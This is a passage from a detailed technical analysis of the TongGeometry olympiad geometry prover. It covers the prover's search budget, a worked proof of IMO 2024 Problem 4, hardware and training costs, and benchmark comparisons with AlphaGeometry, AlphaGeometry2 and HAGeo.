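The models score the candidates before the engine deduces what follows from them, so the search uses the value model's estimate in place of that slow calculation.

In the first round, the policy model generates 256 candidates for a single diagram. The engine runs on 64 of them and skips the other 192. Later rounds start from up to 64 diagrams, so the number skipped depends on whether the 256 applies to each diagram or to the whole round. The preprint does not specify which, and Zhu and colleagues list TongGeometry's search budget as "N/A" in their comparison of provers. The table shows both possibilities for the first five rounds.

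| | 256 per round | 256 per diagram |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates written | 1,280 | 65,792 |
| Engine runs on candidates | 320 | 320 |
| Engine runs avoided | 960 | 65,472 |

If each run took ten seconds, 320 runs would take 100 seconds on 32 cores. Running the engine on every candidate would take nearly seven minutes if there were 256 candidates per round, and almost six hours if there were 256 per diagram.

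AlphaGeometry runs its engine on every candidate, which takes so long that Duan and colleagues had to shrink the search when they retested it on a 64-core machine. To stay within an hour and a half, they cut the beam from 512 to 16 and the depth from 16 rounds to 8, although they raised the number of continuations from 32 to 64. These settings allow at most 7,232 candidates, about 3% of the number in the original search.

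AlphaGeometry2 also needs thousands of runs. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced a rival system called InternGeometry, gives a figure of 16,384 for one search tree with a beam of 128, 32 continuations and four rounds. That figure assumes 4,096 candidates in every round, but the first round has only 32 and the second at most 1,024, so the actual maximum is 9,248.

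Ranking actions before running the engine risks discarding the one that completes the proof. If that action ranks 65th, TongGeometry never runs the engine on it. AlphaGeometry would find the proof regardless of the action's score.

ByteDance's team could avoid this risk once its engine was about 100 times faster. Seed-Geometry runs the engine on every proposal while the language model is still writing others. The team also trained a value model but left it out because its estimates contained large errors that could make an extensive search worse. TongGeometry, by contrast, solved more problems with its value model than without it.

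The amount of searching may explain the difference. Suppose a value model wrongly rates 1% of useless candidates as nearly finished. That is two or three candidates out of 256, which leaves most of a beam of 64 free. But it is about 164 out of 16,384, enough to fill the beam and push out everything useful. A value model is thus most helpful when engine runs are scarce and there are not too many candidates.

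### Problem 4 of 2024 in full

The 2024 olympiad problem needs only one round of this search because one new point is enough. In a triangle ABC with incentre I, the tangents to the incircle parallel to AC and AB meet BC at X and Y. Line AI meets the circumcircle again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The new point Z is the reflection of A in I.

The triangle used earlier, with AB = 13, AC = 14 and BC = 15, satisfies the problem's condition AB < AC < BC and gives convenient coordinates for a sketch:

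| Point | Position | Point | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6.6, 11.2) | L | (3.3, 5.6) |
| B | (0, 0) | X | (5, 0) |
| C | (15, 0) | Y | (9.29, 0) |
| I | (7, 4) | P | (7.5, −5) |
| K | (10.8, 5.6) | Z | (7.4, −3.2) |

In full angles, the proof runs as follows:

1. As explained earlier, a half turn about I takes AC and AB to the tangents parallel to them, so Z lies on both tangents. This makes XZ parallel to AC and YZ parallel to AB.
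2. K is the midpoint of AC and I is the midpoint of AZ, so KI is parallel to CZ. Likewise, LI is parallel to BZ. Therefore ∠[KI, LI] = ∠[CZ, BZ], and the proof no longer needs K and L.
3. YZ is parallel to AB, and Z lies on AP, so ∠[YZ, PZ] = ∠[AB, AP]. In the circumcircle, ∠[AB, AP] = ∠[CB, CP]. Y lies on CB, so Z and C see the segment YP at the same full angle, and C, Y, Z and P lie on one circle.
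4. The same argument with B and C exchanged puts B, X, Z and P on another circle.
5. The first of these circles gives ∠[CZ, PZ] = ∠[BC, PY], since CY is the line BC. The other gives ∠[PZ, BZ] = ∠[PX, BC].
6. Adding these two equations gives ∠[CZ, BZ] = ∠[PX, BC] + ∠[BC, PY] = ∠[PX, PY].

With step 2, this becomes ∠[KI, LI] = ∠[PX, PY], which is the goal that TongGeometry prints as eqangle (KIL, XPY).

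The original problem asks for a proof that two ordinary angles add up to 180°. In the sketch, the turn from IK to IL is about 133.8° anticlockwise, and the turn from PX to PY is about 46.2° clockwise. The turns go in opposite directions, so their sizes add up to 180°. Evan Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) explains that the condition on the side lengths guarantees this, because it puts B, X, Y and C in that order and Z on the other side of BC from A.

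### The machine proofs and the official one

TongGeometry's two proofs follow the same plan, but because they define Z differently, each has to prove what the other assumes.

| Result | Proof with 33 steps | Proof with 46 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Z is on the two tangents | steps 19 and 20 | by construction |
| Z is on the line AI | by construction | step 21 |
| I is the midpoint of AZ | by construction | step 27 |
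| ACZ is similar to AKI, and ABZ to ALI | steps 5 and 6 | steps 34 and 35 |
| The two circles through P and Z | steps 25 and 27 | steps 36 and 37 |
| ∠KIL = ∠XPY | step 33 | step 46 |

The similar triangles remove the midpoints K and L from the problem. They depend on I being the midpoint of AZ, so they appear much later in the longer proof.

Even the 33-step proof is simpler than its length suggests. Its first 32 steps form 16 pairs. In each pair, one step deals with Y and the tangent parallel to AB, and the other does the same for X and the tangent parallel to AC. A person would prove one half and write "similarly" for the other, as in step 4 above, but TongGeometry's engine derives both. The last step combines them.

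Two of the seven official solutions in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) also use Z, which is labeled A′ there. Evan Chen calls it "the most important point to add" because it gets rid of K and L.

Other constructions also work. One official solution marks the point where IX meets CP, and another uses the midpoint of BI. Each of these points helps with only half of the problem, so a complete proof needs a second point for the other half, while Z works for both halves. Another solution adds no points and compares two triangles using the sine rule, an argument that TongGeometry cannot express with its kinds of fact.

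The first official solution also proves the order of the points, which the machine proofs take from the figure. BC is the longest side, so the angle at A is more than 60° and the angle BAP is more than 30°, which makes PB longer than the radius of the circumcircle. PI equals PB, and AP is at most a diameter, so PI is more than half of AP. I is therefore closer to A than to P, and Z lies between I and P.

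The problem selection committee added the condition AB < AC < BC to reduce the number of cases. Without this condition, Z could lie beyond P or coincide with P. If Z and P coincide, the claim that C, Y, Z and P lie on one circle holds automatically, because any three points that are not on a line lie on a circle. According to the official comment, line AP is then tangent to circles BPX and CPY, so this case needs extra care.

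### Proofs that need several linked points

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models fail when a proof needs several linked new points. J and K in the nine-action example show on a small scale why such points are hard to find. J gives the engine a circle through E, I, H and J, but this circle alone implies nothing about the midpoint of BC, and the proof also needs K. After drawing J, the search has to keep a diagram with little visible progress, relying on the value model to predict that one more point will finish the proof.

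The search is less likely to find a proof that needs more new points. If the ranking keeps each useful construction 80% of the time, the search finds a proof with one new point 80% of the time, one with four about 41% of the time, and one with ten about 11% of the time. In practice, later steps are probably less reliable than earlier ones because long constructions are rare in the training data.

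GenesisGeo, the prover of Zhu and colleagues, has the same weakness. Most of its unsolved problems need longer chains than its search allows, and an early mistake can send the search down a useless branch. Because most of its training problems need only one extra point, Zhu and colleagues rewrite the prompt during the search. After the program accepts a new point, they add it to the problem statement and ask the model for the next one, so every prompt looks like a new problem with one point missing.

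Another option is to have the model write several points at once. Chervonyi and colleagues let AlphaGeometry2 do this in some of its search trees, so a search of the same depth can add more points, but they still had to call the model repeatedly. ByteDance's team tried having the model write the whole sequence of constructions at once and got much worse results than with one construction at a time.

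How many auxiliary points a problem needs also depends on the proof. According to Zhu and colleagues, AlphaGeometry2's solution to Problem 6 of 2008 required more than ten. While developing GenesisGeo, they found a proof that needs only two, and an olympiad gold medallist confirmed that it is correct.

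## What runs on one graphics card and what does not

TongGeometry solved each of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 within 38 minutes on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900KF processor and one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for video games. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the program needs only consumer-grade resources. This is true of solving problems with the finished program, but building it took 10,368 processor cores and a set of data-centre cards.

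### Thirty-eight minutes for the slowest problem

The longest time for a single problem was 38 minutes, so the total for all 30 is between 38 minutes and 19 hours.

Press reports are less clear about this. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, says the program proved all 30 problems "within 38 minutes", which sounds like the total time. China Daily extends the claim to all IMO geometry problems from 2000 onward, but IMO-AG-30 contains only some of them. Chervonyi and colleagues count 45 geometry problems between 2000 and 2024, which became 50 when they translated them, and they list no TongGeometry result for this larger set.

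Most of the 30 problems probably took far less than 38 minutes. The rule engine solves 18 of them without adding any points, so the program runs the engine once on each and doesn't need the language models. If each of those 18 took two minutes and each of the other 12 took the full 38, the whole set would take a little over eight hours.

### The language models on the card

The graphics card runs the language models, and the processor runs the rule engine. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a graphics card can process thousands of entries at a time. The engine looks up facts and follows different rules for each diagram, which suits ordinary processor cores better. A prover that chooses its points without a language model doesn't need the card. HAGeo, by Duan and colleagues, works this way and solves 28 of the 30 problems on processors alone.

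The models fit easily in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and, at 16-bit precision (two bytes per parameter), needs an estimated 2.6 GB. The policy and value models together need 5.2 GB, and the extra policy model for long proofs brings the total to 7.8 GB. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a study of automated negotiation, used the same card for models with about 70 billion parameters. Even compressed, these did not fit on the card, so they ran more slowly, partly from the computer's main memory.

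Besides the model's parameters, the card has to store intermediate results for every token of every candidate while the model writes. For a model of this size, that is roughly 0.2 MB per token, so 256 candidates of 200 tokens each would add about 10 GB. Longer problems might force the program to write its candidates in smaller batches, or to store their shared part only once. AlphaGeometry ran into this memory limit with a much smaller model. Its 151 million parameters take about 0.3 GB at 16-bit precision, but Trinh and colleagues could fit at most 32 continuations at a time on an Nvidia V100 card.

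Writing the candidates should be quick. The card reads all 2.6 GB of the model's parameters to produce the next token of every candidate in the batch, which takes about 2.6 milliseconds at the RTX 4090's memory speed of roughly 1,000 GB per second. Including the arithmetic and the value model's scoring, 256 short actions should take seconds at most. If the program writes 256 for each of 64 diagrams, a round might take a minute or two.

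### The rule engine on the processor

The preprint lists 32 i9-13900KF cores, but the chip has 24. Eight are fast cores that each run two threads, or streams of instructions, and 16 are slower cores that each run one. That makes 32 threads, so the preprint's figure is almost certainly a thread count. The negotiation study also lists 24 cores and 32 threads for the closely related i9-14900F. Two threads on one core share its circuits, so they get less done than two separate cores would.

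In each round of the search, the program sends 64 diagrams to the processor. The processor has 32 threads, so half the diagrams have to wait for a free one, and the round isn't over until the slowest has finished. If a round took one minute on the card and six on the processor, a second card would shorten it from seven minutes to six and a half at best, while twice as many cores could shorten it to four. The processor probably accounts for most of the 38 minutes, although news reports stress the single graphics card.

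Four design choices should keep the cost down:

- The language models are small. A model ten times larger would need 26 GB at 16-bit precision and would not fit on the card.
- The program ranks candidates before it runs the engine on them.
- Zhang and colleagues redesigned the engine to be more efficient.
- The engine solves more problems by itself, so fewer of them need a search.

Only the last has its own published measurement: the engine solved 18 problems, while AlphaGeometry's solved 14. Zhang and colleagues have published no timings that separate the other three.

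The 38 minutes are a poor measure of the engine's speed. The thirty-day search for training problems gives a better estimate. It produced about 1.85 billion unique states in 7.5 million core-hours, or about 15 core-seconds per state, including the time for tracing proofs and filtering problems. At this speed, the 320 engine runs of a five-round search would take two and a half minutes on 32 threads. A real search would take longer, because olympiad diagrams with several added points are probably larger than the average generated diagram, but many searches could still finish in well under 38 minutes.

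### AlphaGeometry's 246 cores

Zhang and colleagues compare their desktop computer with the hardware AlphaGeometry needs to solve each of its problems within 90 minutes. They call that hardware "generally unavailable to regular consumers". The figures in the last two rows of the table are the hardware multiplied by the time, so they are upper limits for a single problem.

| | AlphaGeometry | TongGeometry |
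|---|---:|---:|
| Problems solved | 25 | 30 |
| Processor | 246 cores | 24 cores (32 threads) |
| Graphics cards | 4 V100 | 1 RTX 4090 |
| Time per problem | under 90 minutes | under 38 minutes |
| Processor time | 369 core-hours | 15 core-hours |
| Graphics card time | 6 hours | 38 minutes |

On these figures, TongGeometry uses about a twenty-fourth of the processor time and a ninth of the graphics card time. It also solves five more problems, presumably among the harder ones.

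But the two columns report different kinds of figures. Zhang and colleagues timed TongGeometry on the machine in question. Trinh and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry with four graphics cards and a pool of 10,000 CPU workers shared by all 30 problems. They then used the speeds of the engine and the language model to calculate how many workers each problem would have needed on its own to meet a time limit. That limit, 90 minutes, comes from the olympiad, which gives contestants four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaGeometry would have finished sooner with more workers, so the newspaper's statement that TongGeometry takes "less than half the time" compares a measured time with a chosen limit.

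The hardware also differs in age. Nvidia's V100 came out in 2017, while its RTX 4090 and Intel's i9-13900KF came out in 2022. A core in a fast desktop processor usually does more work per second than a core in a shared server, so comparing core counts exaggerates the difference in computing power.

Software can matter even more. Both engines were written in Python, which is slow for this kind of work. ByteDance's C++ version of TongGeometry's engine is roughly 100 times faster, a larger gain than the difference in processor time between the two provers. Comparing the two Python programs is therefore a poor way to estimate how much processor time either method would need in a better implementation.

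AlphaGeometry can also run on much less hardware. The search with a beam of 8, which still solved 21 problems, needed at most 3,872 engine runs, less than 2% of the number in the full search. If the number of workers fell in proportion, about four would be enough instead of 246, and a desktop computer could run four workers.

TongGeometry still reached 30 on the desktop machine, which is a practical advantage. Someone would have to run both programs on the same computer to learn how much of that advantage comes from the method and how much from newer hardware and different code.

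### What it took to build the program

The search for training problems ran on 10,368 cores for 30 days:

10,368 × 24 × 30 = 7,464,960 core-hours

The desktop computer would need about 27 years for this even if each of its 32 threads did as much work as one of those cores. With only its 24 physical cores, it would need 35 years. At an assumed price of two to five cents per core-hour, renting the processors would cost between $150,000 and $370,000.

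Generating AlphaGeometry's data took about the same amount of computation. Trinh and colleagues used 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours, or 7.2 million worker-hours. Zhang and colleagues rely on this comparison when they say in their abstract that TongGeometry found its 6.7 billion problems "within the same computational budget" as existing systems. The phrase refers only to generating the data and doesn't cover the reduced computation on the desktop computer.

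TongGeometry got more out of this computing time. It spent about six core-minutes on each of its 70.7 million unique configurations, while AlphaGeometry spent about 48 worker-minutes on each of its 9 million examples with an auxiliary construction. Some of those examples may share a figure, which would make AlphaGeometry's time per figure even longer. The eightfold difference is only approximate because the two programs filter out duplicates differently.

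Training the models took much less computing. Zhang and colleagues used eight Nvidia A800 cards, a version of the A100 data-centre card made for the Chinese market. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, which gives 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for 1.3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens. Eight A800s running at 40% of their top speed would need about 22 hours for one pass through the data, so the policy model, the value model and the second policy model would together take about three days. The actual time depends on how often the models read the data and how well the cards were used. DeepSeek had already done the far longer training that produced the original code model.

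The RTX 4090 could barely hold one of these models during training. Besides the parameters, standard training methods store a correction for each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. Together these take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 21 GB, which would leave 3 GB for the training examples.

### What a user would need

To run TongGeometry at home, a user needs the rule engine, the trained models and a computer like the one in the test. Someone also has to translate the problem into TongGeometry's drawing language, and the 38 minutes do not include that work.

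The software may be harder to get than the hardware. Simon Frieder called TongGeometry a closed system in 2025. The journal version's abstract mentions the "deployment of a preliminary system" based on TongGeometry, but not a public release of the code, the trained models or the 6.7 billion problems.

Google DeepMind's provers are easier to obtain. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the release of AlphaGeometry's code and model on the day the paper appeared. Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, lists the code under an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. It also reports that users had made 517 copies of it on GitHub. Chervonyi and colleagues also link to public code for AlphaGeometry2.

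Without TongGeometry's trained models, a user with a consumer-grade computer could expect the engine to solve only the 18 problems that need no new points. To solve the rest the way TongGeometry does, the user would have to generate new training data and train the models again. A search as large as the original would take another 7.5 million core-hours.

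## Test results reported in December 2024 and January 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested TongGeometry on IMO-AG-30 and on MO-TG-225, their own set of 225 olympiad problems. TongGeometry solved 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, compared with 25 for AlphaGeometry, and 183 in MO-TG-225, compared with 102.

### The two tests

Each program had 90 minutes per problem, and each prover received the problems in its own drawing language. The team also tested two general language models from OpenAI, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which received the problems as worded in the contests and had to write complete proofs.

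| Solver or group | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 74 |
| Average honourable mention | 14.3 | – |
| Average contestant | 15.2 | – |
| TongGeometry's engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | – |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | – |
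| TongGeometry without its value model | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

An honourable mention goes to a contestant who wins no medal but solves at least one problem completely. MO-TG-225 has no human averages because its problems come from many contests.

Zhang and colleagues graded the two language models leniently on MO-TG-225. When a problem asked for a proof of a well-known theorem, such as the theorem that a triangle's circumcentre, centroid and orthocentre lie on one line, the models often just cited the theorem, and Zhang and colleagues accepted that as a solution. Both models date from 2024, well before the perfect olympiad score that Chen reported, so their results don't show how well current models would do.

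A shared time limit is fair only if the hardware is comparable. AlphaGeometry's score of 25 matches its published result, which relied on a large pool of processors. For MO-TG-225, Zhang and colleagues do not say in the preprint what hardware AlphaGeometry ran on. If it ran on TongGeometry's desktop computer, it could have completed only a fraction of its usual search in 90 minutes, and its score of 102 would understate its ability.

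Results on another test partly support AlphaGeometry's score of 102 on MO-TG-225. Duan and colleagues built HAGeo-409, a test of 409 olympiad problems, and ran AlphaGeometry on it with the reduced search described earlier. It solved 177, or 43%, compared with 45% on MO-TG-225. So 102 is roughly what one would expect from AlphaGeometry on a single machine, though the full search might have done better.

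### Which part of each program solved the problems

Subtracting the scores gives the number of additional problems each part of the two programs helped solve, assuming that adding a part never stops a program from solving a problem it could solve before.

| Part of the program | AlphaGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | TongGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | AlphaGeometry, MO-TG-225 | TongGeometry, MO-TG-225 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
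| Rule engine | 14 | 18 | 74 | 101 |
| Model that proposes points | 11 | 10 | 28 | 76 |
| Value model | – | 2 | – | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 102 | 183 |

TongGeometry's lead on IMO-AG-30 comes from its engine and its value model. Its policy model added one fewer solved problem than AlphaGeometry's language model, but it had only 12 problems left to solve, while AlphaGeometry's had 16.

The policy model matters much more on MO-TG-225. It solved 76 of the 124 problems that TongGeometry's engine could not (61%), while AlphaGeometry's language model solved 28 of the 151 that its engine could not (19%). The policy model therefore accounts for 48 problems of TongGeometry's 81-problem lead over AlphaGeometry, the engine for 27 and the value model for 6.

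It is hard to say why the policy model did so much better, because TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry differed in several ways at once. TongGeometry's model is larger and learned from far more problems with auxiliary constructions. The two programs also search differently, and they may have run on different hardware.

Zhang and colleagues also gave AlphaGeometry the ten problems they had submitted to contests, and it solved three. This is weak evidence that TongGeometry is better, because TongGeometry had generated all ten problems with their proofs and so could not have failed on any.

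### The value model's two extra problems

Zhang and colleagues say that the value model improved performance by 7.1% on IMO-AG-30 and 3.4% on MO-TG-225. These are increases relative to the scores without it:

- IMO-AG-30: (30 − 28) ÷ 28 = 7.1%
- MO-TG-225: (183 − 177) ÷ 177 = 3.4%

The gains equal 6.7% and 2.7% of the problems in the two sets, respectively. Without the value model, TongGeometry left 48 problems in MO-TG-225 unsolved. Adding the model helped it solve one in eight of those.

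Gains this small could be luck. If the value model made no real difference, each problem that only one version solved would be equally likely to be solved by either. The same version would then solve both such problems on IMO-AG-30 half the time. If there were six such problems on MO-TG-225, the same version would solve all of them only about 3% of the time, so that result is better evidence. But a net gain of six could also mean that the value model gained eight problems and lost two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

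The two extra problems in IMO-AG-30 were Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 6 of 2008, which Zhang and colleagues call the most challenging in the set. The 2000 problem starts with the triangle formed by the feet of the three altitudes. The solver reflects each side of this triangle in a line through two of the points where the incircle touches the original triangle, and must prove that each pair of reflected lines meets on the incircle. AlphaGeometry had already solved this problem without a value model.

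The 2008 problem concerns a quadrilateral ABCD whose four sides, extended if necessary, all touch one circle. The diagonal BD cuts the quadrilateral into two triangles, and each triangle has an incircle. The task is to prove that the outer common tangents of the two incircles meet on the first circle. (This is the version that the provers received. The original uses different letters.)

Duan and colleagues' HAGeo, which has no language model, also solved the 2008 problem. Let I be the centre of the first circle and J the incentre of triangle BCD. HAGeo added the feet of the perpendiculars from I to BJ and from B to IC, and its engine then completed the proof. The value model may well have helped TongGeometry keep a useful partial solution, but the problem can be solved without one.

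### How much a score of 30 out of 30 shows

A prover can solve all 30 problems in a test without being able to solve every similar problem. One that solves 95% of such problems on average would solve all 30 about 21% of the time, and one that solves 90% would do so about 4% of the time.

The IMO-AG-30 problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues report that users of a Chinese platform for olympiad mathematics rated them 2.85 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.47 for HAGeo-409. The researchers also solved 25 of the 30 problems, matching AlphaGeometry's published score, by adding points at random and rerunning their engine, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. A score in the mid-twenties therefore doesn't require a good method of choosing points, and only the last few problems distinguish the strong provers.

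The selection of problems also matters, because IMO-AG-30 leaves out those that AlphaGeometry's language could not express. Chervonyi and colleagues report average human scores on these 30 problems and on their fuller set of 50, which covers all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Gold medallists, for example, averaged 40.9 out of 50 and 25.9 out of 30, so by subtraction they averaged 15 out of 20 on the remaining problems.

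| Group or system | The original 30 | The other 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average bronze medallist | 64% | 39% |
| Average silver medallist | 76% | 55% |
| Average gold medallist | 86% | 75% |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 100% | 60% |

The 20 problems missing from IMO-AG-30 were harder for both people and AlphaGeometry2. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems in the smaller set but scored below the gold medalist average on the other 20. Over all 50, it solved 42 problems against the gold medalist average of 40.9, a lead of 1.1 problems compared with 4.1 on the smaller set.

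AlphaGeometry2's language could not express six of the eight problems it missed, because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The language covers 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 66% for the original AlphaGeometry's language. TongGeometry doesn't use inequalities as facts either, so it would probably miss some of the 20 as well.

### Whether MO-TG-225 favours TongGeometry

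MO-TG-225 has seven and a half times as many problems as IMO-AG-30 and leaves more room for improvement. It isn't a random sample of olympiad problems, since it contains only those that the team could express in TongGeometry's language. If it were, TongGeometry's score of 81% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

It is unclear how Zhang and colleagues could select 225 problems from a pool of 196. They may have split problems with several parts, as Chervonyi and colleagues did when they turned 45 problems into 50. Splitting would have had to add at least 29 entries, even if they used the whole pool. One of the two numbers could also be a mistake.

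The test problems' overlap with the pool matters more than the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues say that none of these problems appears in the training data, but the pool's statistics guided the search that produced that data.

If the pool used the feet of perpendiculars often and excentres rarely, the search would have produced training problems with a similar mix, and the models would have had the most practice with the actions most needed on the test. AlphaGeometry's model learned from random diagrams, so it did not have this advantage. The team could have measured the effect by taking the statistics from one half of the pool and testing on the other half.

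The advantage was probably small, because frequencies of drawing actions carry very little information about how to solve any particular problem, and most olympiad problems use the same familiar constructions. TongGeometry also leads on IMO-AG-30, but the preprint doesn't list the 196 problems, so readers can't tell how many of them IMO-AG-30 includes.

### Two newer problems

A problem that appears after a program's training is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues chose Problem 4 of 2024 partly because few written solutions existed when they trained TongGeometry. The program found the two proofs described earlier, and a gold medallist judged them correct.

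The preprint does not include complete proofs for any other olympiad problem. Readers therefore could not check TongGeometry's 30 benchmark proofs the way Duan and colleagues checked the AlphaGeometry proofs that Trinh and colleagues had released.

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues add Problem 2 of 2025, which TongGeometry proved without auxiliary constructions. Two circles with centres M and N cross at A and B, and the first circle is smaller. The line MN meets the first circle at C and the second at D, with C, M, N and D in that order. P is the centre of the circle through A, C and D, and the line AP meets the first circle again at E and the second again at F. H is the point where the altitudes of triangle PMN meet. The task is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP is tangent to the circle through B, E and F.

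Whether the problem was solved "without any auxiliary construction" depends on how it was translated. TongGeometry has no type of fact for tangency between a line and a circle, so the translated problem has to express the goal in another way. For example, it could include the centre O of the circle through B, E and F, and the foot T of the perpendicular from O to the line through H, with OT = OB as the goal. O and T would then be part of the problem rather than auxiliary constructions. They would also help the engine, because OT is the perpendicular bisector of EF, so TE = TF.

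The 2025 result tests only the rule engine, since solving the problem didn't require the language models. Neither problem is especially hard for current geometry provers. Duan and colleagues rate the difficulty of the 2024 problem at 2.5 and the 2025 problem at 3.2, and HAGeo solved each within 20 seconds.

### Claims in the preprint, the journal and the press

Sinha and colleagues passed the gold medallists' average eight months before the TongGeometry preprint, solving 27 of 30 problems with Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together. In the preprint's abstract, Zhang and colleagues say that TongGeometry outperformed gold medallists "for the first time". They do not cite Sinha and colleagues' paper.

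Two separate provers can reasonably count as one system, because a short script can run both and stop when either finds a proof. TongGeometry does have a good claim to the first published perfect score on IMO-AG-30, since the AlphaGeometry2 paper followed two months later.

Chervonyi and colleagues then claimed the same "first" for AlphaGeometry2. They set aside Sinha and colleagues' result because it covered only a subset of IMO problems. That objection applies equally to TongGeometry's result on 30 problems.

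Zhang and colleagues are more careful in the journal version. Its abstract drops "for the first time" and limits the comparison with people to "this specific dataset". According to the newspaper article that Peking University reprinted, they still call TongGeometry the first automated system to pass the gold average on this benchmark, but say they do not claim it beats the average gold medallist at geometry in general. The caveat is right because the 30 problems were easier for people than the other 20. In calling the system the first, however, they still overlook the work of Sinha and colleagues.

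Some news reports left out these limits. China Daily extended the result from the 30 test problems to all IMO geometry problems since 2000. *TongGeometry AI*, an article on the careers website AcademicJobs, gives a score of 25 out of 25 for 2000 to 2024 and an average time of 1.5 seconds. Neither figure matches the published test, which used 30 problems from 2000 to 2022.

China Daily also reported, incorrectly, that a Beijing contest had officially selected three of TongGeometry's problems. The contest used only one, and the other two were on the American shortlist. The Beijing contest was a preliminary round, according to the exam paper reproduced in the preprint. The journal's abstract may have contributed to the error, because it describes all three problems as "selected" without mentioning the shortlist.

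The journal version also describes much of the method that the preprint lacks, including the ten kinds of fact, the guidance for the problem search and the two stages of training. For 13 months, other researchers had TongGeometry's scores but too little detail to reproduce them. To repeat the tests, they would still have to rebuild the program or get a copy from the team.

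## Rival solvers of 2025 and 2026 and the case for guided search

Since TongGeometry's preprint appeared, other teams have built geometry provers that choose auxiliary constructions in very different ways. AlphaGeometry2 uses several language models at once, while HAGeo uses none. Comparing them helps show how much a trained model adds to what a good rule engine and many attempts can achieve without one.

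### AlphaGeometry2's search trees share facts

TongGeometry runs a single beam search. Whatever the engine derives about a diagram is available only to continuations of that diagram, and the program loses it when the diagram drops out of the beam. Chervonyi and colleagues instead run several searches, or trees, side by side and let them exchange results:

1. A language model adds one or more points to a diagram, and the engine computes the closure.
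2. If the closure contains the goal, all the searches stop.
3. If not, the program looks for facts about the original problem's points that the engine could not derive before.
4. It stores those facts in a shared database.
5. The other searches can now use them without adding the same points.

Searches can safely share proven facts because an added point doesn't change the rest of the figure. In the nine-action diagram described earlier, the engine needs J and K to prove that A, I and D lie on one line. Once this is proven, a search whose diagram lacks J and K can use the fact too.

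Suppose a proof needs two such facts, and each takes two extra points. With 100 possible actions per step, a single search has to find the right sequence of four points among 100 million. If two searches can each find one fact, each has only 10,000 sequences to consider. The real saving is smaller, because the models never try every action and many proofs don't split so neatly.

Some of the searches add one point at a time, while others add several. They also differ in depth and width. One runs for ten rounds with 64 partial solutions, and another runs for four rounds with 512. The language models come in several sizes, are based on Google's Gemini, and were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems.

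These models also receive more information than AlphaGeometry's, which received only the problem. Before a model suggests a point, the program gives it three sets of facts: those the engine has derived, others that would follow if the goal were true, and others that hold numerically in the figure.

Google DeepMind's team rewrote the engine as well. A better algorithm and a C++ core made it more than 300 times faster, so a test on 25 olympiad problems took 3.4 seconds instead of nearly 20 minutes. The new engine can also handle a point that has two names. Suppose the goal is to prove that X, where lines a and b cross, lies on a circle. The model can add a point X′ where a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ lies on b, then X′ and X are the same point, and X is on the circle. This is often easier than a direct proof, because the engine can use more facts about angles at a point defined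 as lying on the circle.

The problem language also expanded to cover questions about the size of an angle, linear equations between lengths or angles, and moving points, as in "when X moves along this circle, Z moves along a fixed line".

Of the 42 IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved (84% of the set of 50), the engine solved 16 by itself and needed extra points for the other 26. Chervonyi and colleagues also tried weaker ways of using the models on those 26:

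| How the program used its language models | Solved out of 26 |
|---|---:|
| Only the most likely suggestion | 2 |
| 32 varied suggestions, no search tree | 9 |
| One search tree | 22 |
| Several trees that share facts | 26 |

Even a model trained on hundreds of millions of theorems seldom produces the right points on the first attempt, and most of its value comes from the search around it. The model is useful after little training. After 250 training steps, one model with a single search tree solved 27 of the 50 problems, 11 more than the engine alone, and full training raised that to 38.

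The drawback of AlphaGeometry2 is the hardware it needs. It runs several copies of each model on TPUv4 chips, Google's own AI processors, along with a shared pool of workers for the engine. Chervonyi and colleagues have published a Python version of the engine but not the full search, which depends on Google's internal systems.

AlphaGeometry2 solved only 20 of 30 problems chosen from the hardest that experts had proposed for the IMO but the contest never used. Its engine also has no rules for techniques such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines, and two of the IMO problems it missed call for such techniques.

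### Choosing points without a neural network

HAGeo, by Duan and colleagues, chooses its points by looking for coincidences in the numerical figure. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, but when three cross at the same point, there is usually a reason that a proof may be able to use.

The point Z in Problem 4 of 2024 is a good example. In the triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 used earlier, the line AI and both extra tangents meet at Z = (7.4, −3.2). HAGeo's first heuristic lists any point where at least three lines meet, so it would list Z. HAGeo uses the coordinates only to find the point. It then constructs Z as the intersection of two of the lines, and the engine still has to prove that the third passes through it.

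AlphaGeometry2 solved the same problem with another point, E, the foot of the perpendicular from A to the line BI. Chervonyi and colleagues list this solution among those their experts credit with "superhuman creativity". In the same triangle, E is at (9.8, 5.6), which is on the line KL because K and L are also at height 5.6. Another of HAGeo's heuristics lists the foot of a perpendicular when it happens to fall on a second line, so it would list E too if BI and KL are among the lines in the diagram.

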